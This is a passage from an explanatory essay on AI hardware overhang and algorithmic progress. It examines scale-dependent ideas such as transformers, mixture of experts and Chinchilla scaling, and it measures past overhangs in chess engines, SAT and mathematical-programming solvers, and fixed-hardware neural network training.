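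The new model must also fit the machines. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. Even at 8 bits each, storing them takes at least nine H100s, and conversations need additional memory. Those chips must exchange data quickly while the model runs, so a cluster with plenty of computing power but slow connections would gain much less from the same design.

### Moving machines into a larger run

A lab can also raise capability by giving a training run more of the chips it already has. This adds physical compute and is not software progress, but the gains from the two multiply. If the example lab moves 20,000 research chips into its final run, the run grows from 5,000 chips to 25,000. An idea with a compute-equivalent gain of 2 would then bring the run's effective compute to ten times its original level.

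The stock of chips that could in principle move is very large. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that between 12 and 16 million were operating, depending on how long installation takes. The five US labs with the most compute had about 6 million between them:

| Lab | H100-equivalents, December 2025 (median estimate) | 90% interval |
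|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The stock has grown quickly since then. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, Google's AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. That is more than OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

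Developers disclose little about their largest training runs, and Epoch AI has limited data on closed models after early 2025. One exception is Grok 3, which xAI trained on Colossus, a cluster in Memphis with more than 100,000 H100s, or about 0.6% of the 16 million chips operating at the end of 2025. Later runs have probably been larger, but even one ten times the size would have used about 6% of that stock.

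Training runs can grow faster than the stock of chips for a while if labs give training a larger share of their compute. Epoch AI made this point in a newsletter post arguing that growth in compute will slow down. New chips take about six months to arrive if a lab buys them, one to two years if it needs a new data centre, and four to five years if somebody must build a new chip factory. Epoch AI estimates that labs could still increase training compute fivefold a year for another one to two years by shifting compute to training.

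The share can't rise indefinitely, because a run can't use more than all of a lab's chips. The post put the growth of OpenAI's compute stock at about 2.2-fold a year. If runs grow fivefold a year while the stock grows 2.2-fold, their share rises about 2.3-fold a year. A lab that starts at 10% reaches 23% after one year and 52% after two, and after three it would need more chips than it has. But the 2.2-fold figure measures growth in spending and leaves out improvements in chips. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's computing power had quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate the share would rise by only a quarter each year, and a lab could sustain the increase for much longer.

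A company can also get more compute by renting another company's machines, without anyone building a new data centre. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a newer site from xAI, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI works through a case in which the two leading labs start with 20% of the world's compute and expand a third faster than everybody else. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

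Much of the installed compute is hard to shift to new uses, however. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and they have other uses for it. Google gives about half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud business, which has contracts with outside customers. Meta uses a large share of its chips to choose posts and advertisements for its users. Labs that want more compute are bidding against each other, and the price of an hour of chip time rose by about 30% in early 2026.

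Chips moved from serving customers to training may not suit a large training run, which works best on thousands of identical chips in one place with fast links between them. A count in H100-equivalents does not reflect these differences because it compares only peak calculating speed. Amodei points out that the H20, a chip Nvidia sold in China, is worse for training than for running models. A lab that moved a mixed collection of chips to training could lose much of their nominal computing power.

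Moving chips out of research also leaves the lab able to run fewer experiments to find and test the next improvement. The example lab's larger run would leave it with 25,000 research chips instead of 45,000. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI did the opposite with GPT-5, using less compute for the final run than it had for the predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's spending on research compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI attributes the smaller run to strong market pressure, since a larger one would have taken more time.

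## Ideas that pay off only at larger scale

Most of the calculations so far used the same compute-equivalent gain for an idea at every size of training run. But some ideas do little for a small model, or even make it worse, and help only when a developer trains a much larger one. The value of such an idea depends on how much hardware labs have when somebody finds it.

### Shifting the curve and steepening it

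Developers usually track training with a number called the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text, so lower is better. Over a wide range, loss falls as a power of training compute C:

L = L₀ + k·C^(−a)

L₀ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The constant k sets how high the curve lies, and a sets how steeply it falls.

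An idea that lowers k shifts the curve and gives the same gain at every size, while one that raises a steepens the curve, so its gain grows with compute. If the new slope is a′, the old method needs compute proportional to C^(a′/a) to match a run of size C, so the gain grows as C^(a′/a − 1). With a′/a = 1.4, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.4, or about 2.5.

Suppose a steepening idea with that ratio breaks even at the size of today's largest run, and the largest run triples every year along with hardware. The idea gives no gain today, but it multiplies effective compute by 1.6 after one year and by 2.4 after two. Suppose also that a lab finds it today and someone else would have found it in two years. If all other progress multiplies effective compute by 9 a year, as before, the early discovery makes capability levels arrive two months earlier on average. An idea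 that gave a constant 2.4x gain from today would make them arrive four months earlier.

Scale also affects how soon other people notice an idea. A 1.1x gain is hard to tell from noise in a test, but a 2.4x gain is easy to see. An idea whose gain grows with scale therefore becomes useful at about the time it becomes obvious to everybody. Both effects favour the wash-out argument, because hardware growth determines when the idea is worth having.

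### The XLab experiments

The small experiments that Josephson reported were part of a study at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab), which tested whether several well-known ideas pay off only at larger scale. He said the test model had 165 million parameters, but the team's paper, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025), describes two models of about 50 and 110 million. The team trained each model for 50,000 steps without any of the ideas and recorded its loss, then added an idea and counted the steps needed to reach the same loss. A gain below 1 means that the idea made training less efficient.

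| Idea | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (rescales the numbers inside the network to keep training stable) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings (encode how far apart two words are) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (each word looks at only some of the earlier words) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

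The combined 3.5x gain therefore comes from the smaller model, and nearly all of it from layer normalisation and rotary embeddings. FlashAttention cut the smaller model's training time from 106 minutes to 83, but this speedup doesn't show up in a count of steps.

Sanderson and colleagues classify layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention as independent of compute, and multi-query and sparse attention as dependent on it. Their results fit these labels only loosely. The combined gain from the supposedly independent ideas fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. The larger model finished training with a lower loss with sparse attention than without any changes. By the team's definition, that should give a gain above 1, but their table lists 0.96.

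Multi-query attention fits the pattern of ideas that pay off only at larger scale, though mostly because it saves memory when the trained model is run. In the 2019 tests, it made the part of the model that writes text about 12 times faster.

In the experiments, scale-dependent ideas did less harm as models grew, but the tests stopped before any benefit appeared. For evidence of large benefits, the team relied on earlier results, chiefly those for the transformer. In the 2017 tests that introduced it, the best earlier system for translating English into French took 7.7 × 10^19 operations to train, while a transformer that did about as well took 3.3 × 10^18, 23 times fewer. A larger transformer roughly matched a group of older models that had taken 52 times as much compute. The paper therefore puts the transformer's gain at 20 to 50x, and Josephson's article puts it at 10 to 50x. Josephson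 guesses that scale-dependent ideas account for perhaps 99% of all gains so far.

That guess goes well beyond the experiments. The team stopped at 50,000 of the about 600,000 steps in a full training run and measured only loss, not what the models could do. They kept the training data fixed and left out post-training and techniques for running models. The transformer figures also compare systems at only one or two sizes, so they can show a big gain but not that it grows with scale.

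### The transformer against the design it replaced

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how the gains from algorithms change with scale. It started from a puzzle in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical study of published models. The 2024 study estimated that the total gain from algorithms over nine years was about 20,000x, but that the transformer contributed only 7.2x (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7x). If the transformer contributed so little, many other ideas must have made up the rest.

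Gundlach and colleagues looked for such ideas by undoing a small modern transformer's improvements one at a time and measuring how much extra compute the model needed. The gains were 1.87x from better normalisation, 1.44x from rotary embeddings, 1.17x from a newer activation function (the step that makes a network's response non-linear), and less than 1.05x from newer learning-rate schedules. Such gains multiply to about 3.5x, but undoing four improvements at once made a difference of only 1.33x. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in a Model T, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates each part's contribution.

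They then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one word at a time and was the standard design for language before 2017. The fitted slope a was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer, a ratio of 1.39. The transformer with its later improvements removed had a slope of 0.089, so most of the increase in slope came from the switch from LSTMs, and the later improvements mostly shifted the curve.

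The transformer was 6.3 times more compute-efficient than the LSTM at around 10^15 operations (7.9 times in a revised calculation) and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating these trends to 2 × 10^23 operations, the estimated size of a frontier run in 2025, gives a total gain of 21,400x over the LSTM, of which the switch to transformers contributes a factor of 846. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that the same ideas would have been worth only 155x if runs had stayed at 10^18 operations. The remaining factor of about 140 comes from using them on more hardware.

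This explains how algorithms can seem to improve steadily while few new ideas appear. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a modern model's advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year simply because training runs get bigger, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer doesn't grow at all. Someone who discovered the transformer early would therefore have gotten most of that 21,400x gain no sooner than everyone else, because they would still have had to wait for the hardware.

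However, Epoch AI points out that the conclusion about frontier models extends the lines by five orders of magnitude or more, because the transformer runs stop at about 10^18 operations and the LSTM runs below 10^17. The team was short of compute and ran its final experiments in three days on eight older Nvidia chips. The estimated total gain at 2023 compute was 6,930x in one version of the calculation and 3,360x in a revision. In a sensitivity test on the revised figure, the team changed the gap between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at 10^16 operations fixed, and the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. Scale-dependent ideas still accounted for most of the gain in each case. The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have hardly tried with LSTMs.

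The other scale-dependent change Gundlach and colleagues describe is a correction to the rule for dividing extra compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending it mostly on larger models. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion, a rule now named after their model, Chinchilla. Calculated from Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the gain from the correction is 1.2x at 10^20 operations, 3.4x at 10^22 and 7.3x at 10^23.

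This may be the clearest case of compute overhang, because the correction required neither new hardware nor a new kind of network. Labs that followed the 2020 rule left more of their compute's potential unused as their runs grew, and they could recover all of it in the next run by dividing the same compute differently.

### DeepSeek-V3 as a test

DeepSeek-V3 performed at least as well as Llama 3.1 405B after training for about one eleventh as many chip-hours. Josephson sees this as only limited evidence that good ideas can replace hardware, because the most important of DeepSeek's methods work best at scale.

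Mixture of experts is the main candidate for an idea that pays off only at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that it doubles efficiency at every size. Forethought cites two later studies that found larger gains, 7x at 10^22 operations and 20x at 10^20, and in both the gain kept growing with compute. The studies disagree about how large the gain is, since the smaller run had the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues note that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures for its chip-hours.

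Even if mixture of experts does need scale, existing clusters were already large enough. A run of DeepSeek-V3's size would have used no more than about 2% of xAI's Colossus cluster, so nobody had to wait for more chips to be made. DeepSeek-V3 is therefore evidence that a scale-dependent idea can still produce a jump when existing machines are large enough. It is weaker evidence for a lasting head start. If the method makes performance rise faster with compute, a rival with fifty times as many chips gains more from it than DeepSeek did, once it has read DeepSeek's published description.

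### Can small experiments find these ideas?

Tom Davidson of Forethought doubts that researchers need huge runs to find scale-dependent ideas. In Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, he argues that they may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use smaller and smaller fractions of a lab's compute. Data from Gundlach and colleagues give his view some support. The transformer's steeper slope is visible between 10^15 and 10^17 operations, in runs that are tiny by current standards, if researchers test the idea at several sizes. But Gundlach and colleagues already knew which design to test and had years of other people's advice on how to tune it.

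Josephson accepts that results from small experiments can be extrapolated to larger scale, but thinks "small" now means something larger than it used to. An experiment on a few hundred H100s is small compared with a GPT-4 training run, but far larger than most researchers could have run a few years ago. In his view, labs with a lot of compute keep an advantage because their small experiments are big enough to show which ideas scale.

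The 2020 rule about model size shows the danger of relying too much on extrapolation. Later work traced the mistake, which took two years to correct, partly to the small size of the original experiments. Small experiments can evidently make an idea look better or worse than it proves to be at scale. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small tests but fail in large ones.

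If Davidson is right, labs will often know about an idea that helps only at larger scale before they have the hardware to use it, and its benefits will arrive gradually as hardware grows. If Josephson is right, labs will tend to find such ideas when they already have the hardware, and the benefits will come in larger steps.

### Gains that come from better data

Besides scale-dependence, better training data could explain fast software progress. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, but their designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. Epoch AI cites the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most of the gain came from data, as developers moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and synthetic text.

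Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a direct test using one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. Models were trained on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 operations and scored on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text was equivalent to using 12x more compute, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was equivalent to using 3.7x more. Together, the two changes gave about 1.57x a year, or roughly 15x over the six years, much less than the 44x expected from multiplying the separate gains.

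Better data can raise capability without more hardware, which favours the overhang side. Epoch AI observed that capabilities kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little. Better data would help explain this, while scale-dependence can't.

But the gain from data may shrink with scale. According to the paper reporting the experiment, a small model may have little capacity and need carefully chosen text, while a large model can absorb poor text without much harm. Forethought cites a study claiming that filtering text helps less as compute grows, until it is better not to filter at all. Forethought puts current frontier runs at about 10^26 operations, ten million times larger than the biggest in the experiment, so the 12x gain could be much smaller at the frontier. A lab that finds a better filter early would then see its advantage shrink as its runs grow, even if nobody copied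 the filter.

### When the hardware comes first

The steepening idea from the start of this section breaks even at today's largest run, so a lab that finds it today gains nothing at first. If nobody finds it until runs have grown a hundredfold, it gives 6.3x on the day of its discovery, and after a ten-thousandfold increase it gives 40x. Forethought makes the same point with an idea that would give 3x now and 100x later. In this case scale-dependence supports the overhang argument, because the unused gain grows with hardware until someone finds the idea.

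The transformer may be such a case. Forethought used an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures to estimate the transformer's gain over the LSTM at about 91x for runs of the usual size when it appeared in 2017. That is an extrapolation, but translation results from the same year suggest a gain of 20 to 50x. The transformer was also ahead at the smallest sizes Gundlach and colleagues tested, so it could have paid off years earlier.

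RLHF and reasoning training are the most interesting recent candidates. Epoch AI thinks both would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2 but probably matter a great deal at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Researchers had the basic idea of RLHF early, as Christiano's failed attempt in 2017 shows, but had to wait for models good enough to use it on.

There is a plausible reason why reasoning training would pay off only at larger scale. Developers give the model problems with checkable answers and reinforce the attempts that succeed. With 64 attempts per problem, a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would produce a success to learn from on fewer than 1% of the problems, while one that succeeds once in 20 would produce one on about 96%. A modest improvement in the underlying model could therefore take the method from useless to very effective.

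The evidence that some ideas pay off only at larger scale is still thin. Forethought reports that small models given reasoning training level off far below larger ones, but calls this suggestive and knows of no study that measures the gain at different sizes. RLHF is a weaker example than it first appears, because InstructGPT's gain of over 3,900 at following instructions implies that RLHF already helped models far smaller than GPT-3.

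Anyone who finds such an idea late gets a large jump, but others may soon find it too. Forethought argues that as compute grows, an idea whose advantage increases with scale becomes harder to overlook. If nobody had invented the transformer, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by perhaps 100x, compared with 1,000x for a good one, and somebody would soon stumble on it. This assumes that somebody tries the idea at a large enough scale. A team that tested sparse attention only on XLab's smaller model would have seen efficiency fall by half and had little reason to try a bigger one.

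## How much better old machines run with newer software

Past overhangs are easier to measure than today's, because the better software now exists. Researchers can run it on an old computer, or limit a new computer to the old one's speed, and compare the result with what people managed at the time.

### Chess on a 1994 computer

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 chips designed only for chess. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the forum user hippke tested how much hardware a better program would have needed.

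The program was Stockfish 8, one of the strongest that work without a neural network. Such programs search ahead through possible positions, and a slower computer searches fewer of them in the time allowed, so hippke simulated slower computers by limiting how many positions Stockfish could search per game. He ran 10,000 games between limited and less limited versions, with some older programs for comparison, and used the results to give each version an Elo rating. On the Elo scale, which chess players also use, a player rated 100 points higher scores about 64% of the available game points. Hippke then used old benchmark results to convert positions searched into MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and MIPS into the year when PCs reached that speed.

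Stockfish 8 was rated about 3,400 at full speed and 2,850, the same as Kasparov, at 68 MIPS. A 100 MHz 486 PC, on sale from 1994, ran at 70 MIPS. With Stockfish 8, an ordinary desktop computer could have played at the champion's level three years before IBM's supercomputer did. The overhang at its largest was slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or two to three orders of magnitude of compute, by hippke's estimate.

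By hippke's estimate, the compute figures could be wrong by about 20%, and certainly by less than 50%, which matters little when the gap is a factor of 100 or more. The dates are less certain. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) used measured Stockfish speeds on real PCs instead of MIPS, and moved the date when Stockfish could have reached Kasparov's level on a PC from 1994 to 1997. Programs of the time did not reach that level on PCs until about 2006, so the overhang was still nearly ten years.

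The follow-up's own data fit the earlier date better. In those data, Stockfish needs to search about 83,000 positions per move to reach a rating of 2,850. At the calibration's 22.5 seconds per move, that is about 3,700 positions a second, and hippke lists a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 at 6,200 positions a second. The overhang may also have been larger than measured, because hippke did not adapt Stockfish to old processors, and doing so might have made it a few times faster.

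Modern software has much less of an advantage on very slow machines, such as PCs from the 386 era, around 1989, because they can't do much with any algorithm. Halving the number of positions Stockfish searched lowered its rating by only 14 points at the top of the range but by 335 at the bottom.

Leela Chess Zero, which evaluates positions with a neural network, uses slow hardware less efficiently than Stockfish 8. It needed about twice as much compute to reach a rating of 3,000, and older machines may not have enough memory for its larger networks. Training the network also requires hardware that nobody had in the 1990s.

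Later hardware also helped to produce Stockfish. Its developers test their changes by playing thousands of very fast games. The newest processor in hippke's list, from 2021, searches more than 10,000 times as many positions a second as the 1995 Pentium, so programmers in 1995 could not have tested ideas on a similar scale. The experiment shows what software a 486 could have run, but probably no one could have written software that good for it in 1994.

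Paul Christiano asked for the opposite test, an old program on new hardware. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke first tried Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s, but it lost all 1,000 of its games against a current Stockfish, so its rating could not be measured. hippke then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much compute to play as well, which is about 1.5x a year over eight years. PC processors of similar price became 8 times faster in that time, or 1.3x a year. Software explains 50–70% of the improvement, depending on how the ratings are measured. All of these games lasted 30 seconds or less, and the split between software and hardware might differ in longer ones.

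### Solvers for logic and planning problems

A SAT solver checks whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran recent solvers on a 1999 PC and old solvers on a 2019 server. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems.

| Solver | Year | Solved on the 1999 PC | Solved on the 2019 server |
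|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers averaged 94 problems on the old PC, and the old solvers averaged 80 on the new server. Each team solved 124 problems if we count every problem that at least one of its solvers finished. On this test, about twenty years of better software was worth at least as much as twenty years of better hardware. However, the researchers chose problems within reach of the old solvers and the old PC, and they warn that other problems might give different results. MapleSat19 won a major competition in 2019 but was the weakest of the new solvers on the old PC. The researchers suspect that its developers had tuned it closely to modern hardware.

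Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest way to supply a chain of shops. Mixed-integer programming is a harder version in which some quantities, such as the number of lorries, must be whole numbers. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared the best solvers from around 2001 and from 2020 on the same modern computer. The 2020 solvers were about 9 times faster on linear problems and about 50 times faster on mixed-integer ones. Hardware had become about 20 times faster, judging by how much faster an old solver ran on the new machine.

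These averages leave out the problems on which software helped most. One benchmark set included 149 problems that no old solver could solve within 24 hours, so there is no old time to compare with the new one. Koch and colleagues point out that researchers could get any speed-up they liked by including more such problems and allowing more time.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that commercial solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on 1,892 mixed-integer problems with hardware held fixed, a total speedup of nearly 700,000x. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a similar figure, 780,000x from software between 1991 and 2015, compared with about 570,000x from hardware between 1993 and 2015. But Koch and colleagues report that when another researcher directly compared the 1991 and 2007 versions of one commercial solver, the average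 gain was only 68x. The 1991 version solved just 15% of the problems within the limit of about eight hours, and nobody knows how long it would have needed for the rest.

### Neural networks on fixed hardware

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. It had 9,760 parameters, and training took three days on a Sun workstation. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it on a laptop, where training took 90 seconds, and then added techniques developed since 1989 without enlarging the network.

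| Version (each adds to the one before) | Errors on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 1989 network | 82 |
| Newer loss function | 87 |
| Newer optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters) | 72 |
| Shifting the training images by up to a pixel, with longer training | 43 |
| Dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and a simpler activation function, with longer training | 32 |

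The changes cut errors by about 60%, and reading a digit took no more compute than before. Training needed almost four times as much compute, which would have taken nearly 12 days on the Sun workstation. After that, Karpathy found few easy improvements. A transformer of about the same size did worse. Seven times as much training data brought the errors down to 24, and he concluded that going much further would have required a bigger computer.

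Karpathy could also test an idea in a few minutes, whereas LeCun's group would have waited days for each result, and he already knew which ideas had worked for other people. As with Stockfish, the workstation could have produced better results with newer software, but its owners could not easily have found the improvements.

Language models offer a cleaner test, because programmers compete to train one quickly on fixed hardware. In Keller Jordan's *modded-nanogpt*, the task is to train a model to a set loss on a given collection of web text, using eight H100 chips. Contestants started from a script that Karpathy published in 2024, which took 45 minutes. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025), they had cut this to 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year. In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported a new record of 77.34 seconds, down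 from 79.7.

Contestants have sped up training about 35-fold in roughly two years on the same hardware. The first 15x took about eight months, and the next 2.3x took about 17 months. One reader of the 2025 post said they had thought the contest had run out of improvements after the first 15x.

A 35-fold gain in two years would be about 6x a year, but *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), by a member of Gundlach's team, gives only 1.6x a year. The difference is mostly because the paper spreads the gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, since Karpathy's script reproduced GPT-2, a 2019 design. This seems the better choice for estimating the field's progress, because contestants could add ideas that others had already found, such as rotary embeddings. The two-year figure is also useful for measuring overhang, because it shows how quickly a group can collect gains that are already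 available once it starts looking for them.

The author also lists reasons why the contest may overstate progress. Some of the tricks probably work only for this model size or this test, and Jordan has said he doesn't expect all of them to work at larger scale. Contestants can also start from a poor script. In *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining*, a similar contest for a small model that makes predictions from tables, the record on a single chip fell from 74.32 minutes to 0.92. Some of that 81-fold gain may reflect how little anyone had optimised the original script.

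The same author compares the cost of training a larger version of GPT-2, which fell from an estimated $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019 to $672 when Karpathy did it in 2024. Cheaper hardware explains about 10x of the fall, better data and less repetition of it about 3x, and fuller use of the chips a little over 2x. The author warns that the estimates of prices and of the amount of original training could each be wrong by a factor of four.

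Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models that used about the same amount of training compute. gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, does substantially better than GPT-3, from 2020, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Epoch AI used the rise in MMLU scores with training compute among earlier GPT models to estimate that software efficiency had improved by 2–5x a year. At that rate, after five years the machines that trained GPT-3 could have produced a model that would have taken 32 to about 3,000 times as much compute with 2020 methods.

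This comparison probably overstates the 2020 overhang, since distillation and tuning to benchmarks can make a model look more efficient than it is. Unlike the earlier GPT models in the comparison, gpt-oss-20b also reasons before it answers, which takes more compute per question.

The newer model runs on far less hardware. Its roughly 20 billion parameters take up about 10 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so it fits on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would take up 88 gigabytes at the same precision, more than an 80-gigabyte H100 can hold.

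### Why a large overhang need not mean a large jump

The totals in these experiments combine many ideas that people found over years or decades. Reaching the NanoGPT contest's 35x gain would have taken 37 improvements of 10% each. The real improvements vary in size, but in the contest's version for a larger model, most records beat the previous one only modestly. The 32x gain in chess came over ten major versions of Stockfish.

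Someone who finds one idea early gets only the gain from that idea. At the ninefold yearly growth assumed earlier, a 10% improvement equals about 16 days of growth. The ten-year overhang in chess therefore doesn't show that a clever programmer in 1994 could have brought computer chess forward by ten years, because the programmer would have needed most of the later ideas as well.

The total gain is not quite the sum of the gains from small ideas, because ideas can depend on one another. Koch and colleagues found that they could not divide a solver's gain among its features. One feature may simplify a problem enough for another to simplify it further, and if an engineer switches one off, the others may make up for part of the loss. An idea found early may therefore help little until the ideas that complement it are found.

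Single methods do sometimes bring large gains. The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote SAT solvers from several periods in a uniform style, and Fichte and colleagues ran them on the same 200 problems. The oldest kind, which tries values and backs up when it hits a contradiction, solved 4 problems on the 2019 server. A newer kind, which also records the cause of each contradiction to avoid repeating the mistake, solved 98. On the 1999 PC they solved 6 and 31, so the newer method helped more on the faster machine. Even this gain came from several techniques that researchers developed over a few years. A program that simplifies problems beforehand also raised the older method's score on the server from 4 to 45.

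An average over many tasks can also hide jumps on particular ones. Koch and colleagues write that a mixed-integer problem usually goes from unsolvable to solved because of a better algorithm. People who need that problem solved see a sudden change, even if the average over a thousand problems rises steadily. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* partly attributes the smoothness of its 21-year trend to this effect.

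### How much room may remain

In 2020 hippke guessed that future algorithms would make 100 to 1,000 times better use of 2020 hardware. The guess extends the chess result to other problems, and hippke asked others to check whether it holds there. Epoch AI's comparison covers roughly the right period, since OpenAI trained GPT-3 on hardware from around 2020, and its range of 32x to 3,000x includes hippke's. But if software has already improved that much on 2020 machines, the guess is of little use for estimating how much improvement is left in 2026.

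More recent guesses are no better supported. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on doom from foom 2* expected software alone to bring perhaps one to three orders of magnitude of improvement before progress would have to wait for new hardware. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* suggests that the training efficiency of small language models could improve by several more orders of magnitude, at least if people can change the design substantially. However, hippke expects diminishing returns on any one machine, and limited memory can rule out some programs entirely.

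Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's learning might inform AI safety, thinks the overhang is far larger. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 card could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. This assumes that people have found the right algorithm and spent a few years making it efficient.

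Byrnes uses the brain as an upper limit on the computing power and memory needed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated that between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross the brain's synapses each second, and that imitating each one takes 1 to 100 operations. Byrnes thinks the lower values are closer, which gives at most 10^14 operations a second, roughly the card's peak speed. He would reduce that by perhaps a factor of 100, since a computer could run the brain's algorithm without simulating its cells. A laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a calculator doing the same multiplication. He also estimates that the brain stores at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes, which is about half of the card's memory.

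If he is right, each of the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025 could run at least one such AI. Training might also take little compute. A person who learns for 30 years at 10^14 operations a second uses about 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the compute of a current frontier run. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) takes seriously the possibility that a small team with very little compute could go from an unimpressive system to a superhuman one within weeks or months. This would be a large jump from a single idea, unlike the gradual gains in the experiments.

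Each step of the estimate is uncertain. Carlsmith's full range runs up to 10^17 operations a second, a thousand times Byrnes's figure, and Byrnes says he gives no justification for the extra factor of 100. In early 2023 the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 operations a second, although the AI it described had to meet a lower standard than Byrnes's.

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote an influential AI forecast based on comparisons with the brain, gave another reason for doubt. If training took so little compute, developers could quite possibly have done it with less than the largest training run of 2019 used, but nobody did. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes answers that the brain's learning algorithm is fundamentally different from today's neural networks, so there is no reason to expect the two to need similar amounts of compute. That explains why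 existing methods have not succeeded, but it gives little reason to think anyone will find the other algorithm soon.

Byrnes accepts that very profitable technologies rarely appear many years after they became possible, though he names a few exceptions, including wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. One reader of his 2025 essay noted that several rival designs match the transformer without clearly beating it, and took this as a sign that most gains come from scale. Another replied that the designs may share a limit because they all take the same general approach. A third pointed out that a training run of 3 × 10^23 operations, perhaps as many as a human brain performs in a lifetime, had only recently become cheap, at about $200,000. Until then, few groups could afford to test a new learning algorithm at that size.

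## Whether past jumps were absorbed by the trend

Even a large overhang may not show up on a chart of progress if people use it up through many small ideas. Occasionally, though, one idea or one model has raised capability a good deal at once. The years after such a jump show whether progress returned to its earlier trend.

### What can follow a jump

Suppose an index of AI capability stands at 100 and has been rising by 10 points a year. A new idea adds 6 points at once, about seven months of ordinary progress. Two years later the old line would be at 120, and the index could have done any of the following:

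| What follows the jump | Index after two years | Growth after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the old line | 120 | 7 points a year |
| A parallel, higher line | 126 | 10 points a year |
| A steeper line | 136 | 15 points a year, for example |
| No visible departure | Somewhere around 120 | Impossible to tell from ordinary scatter |

The last row applies if new models usually land several points above or below the line anyway.

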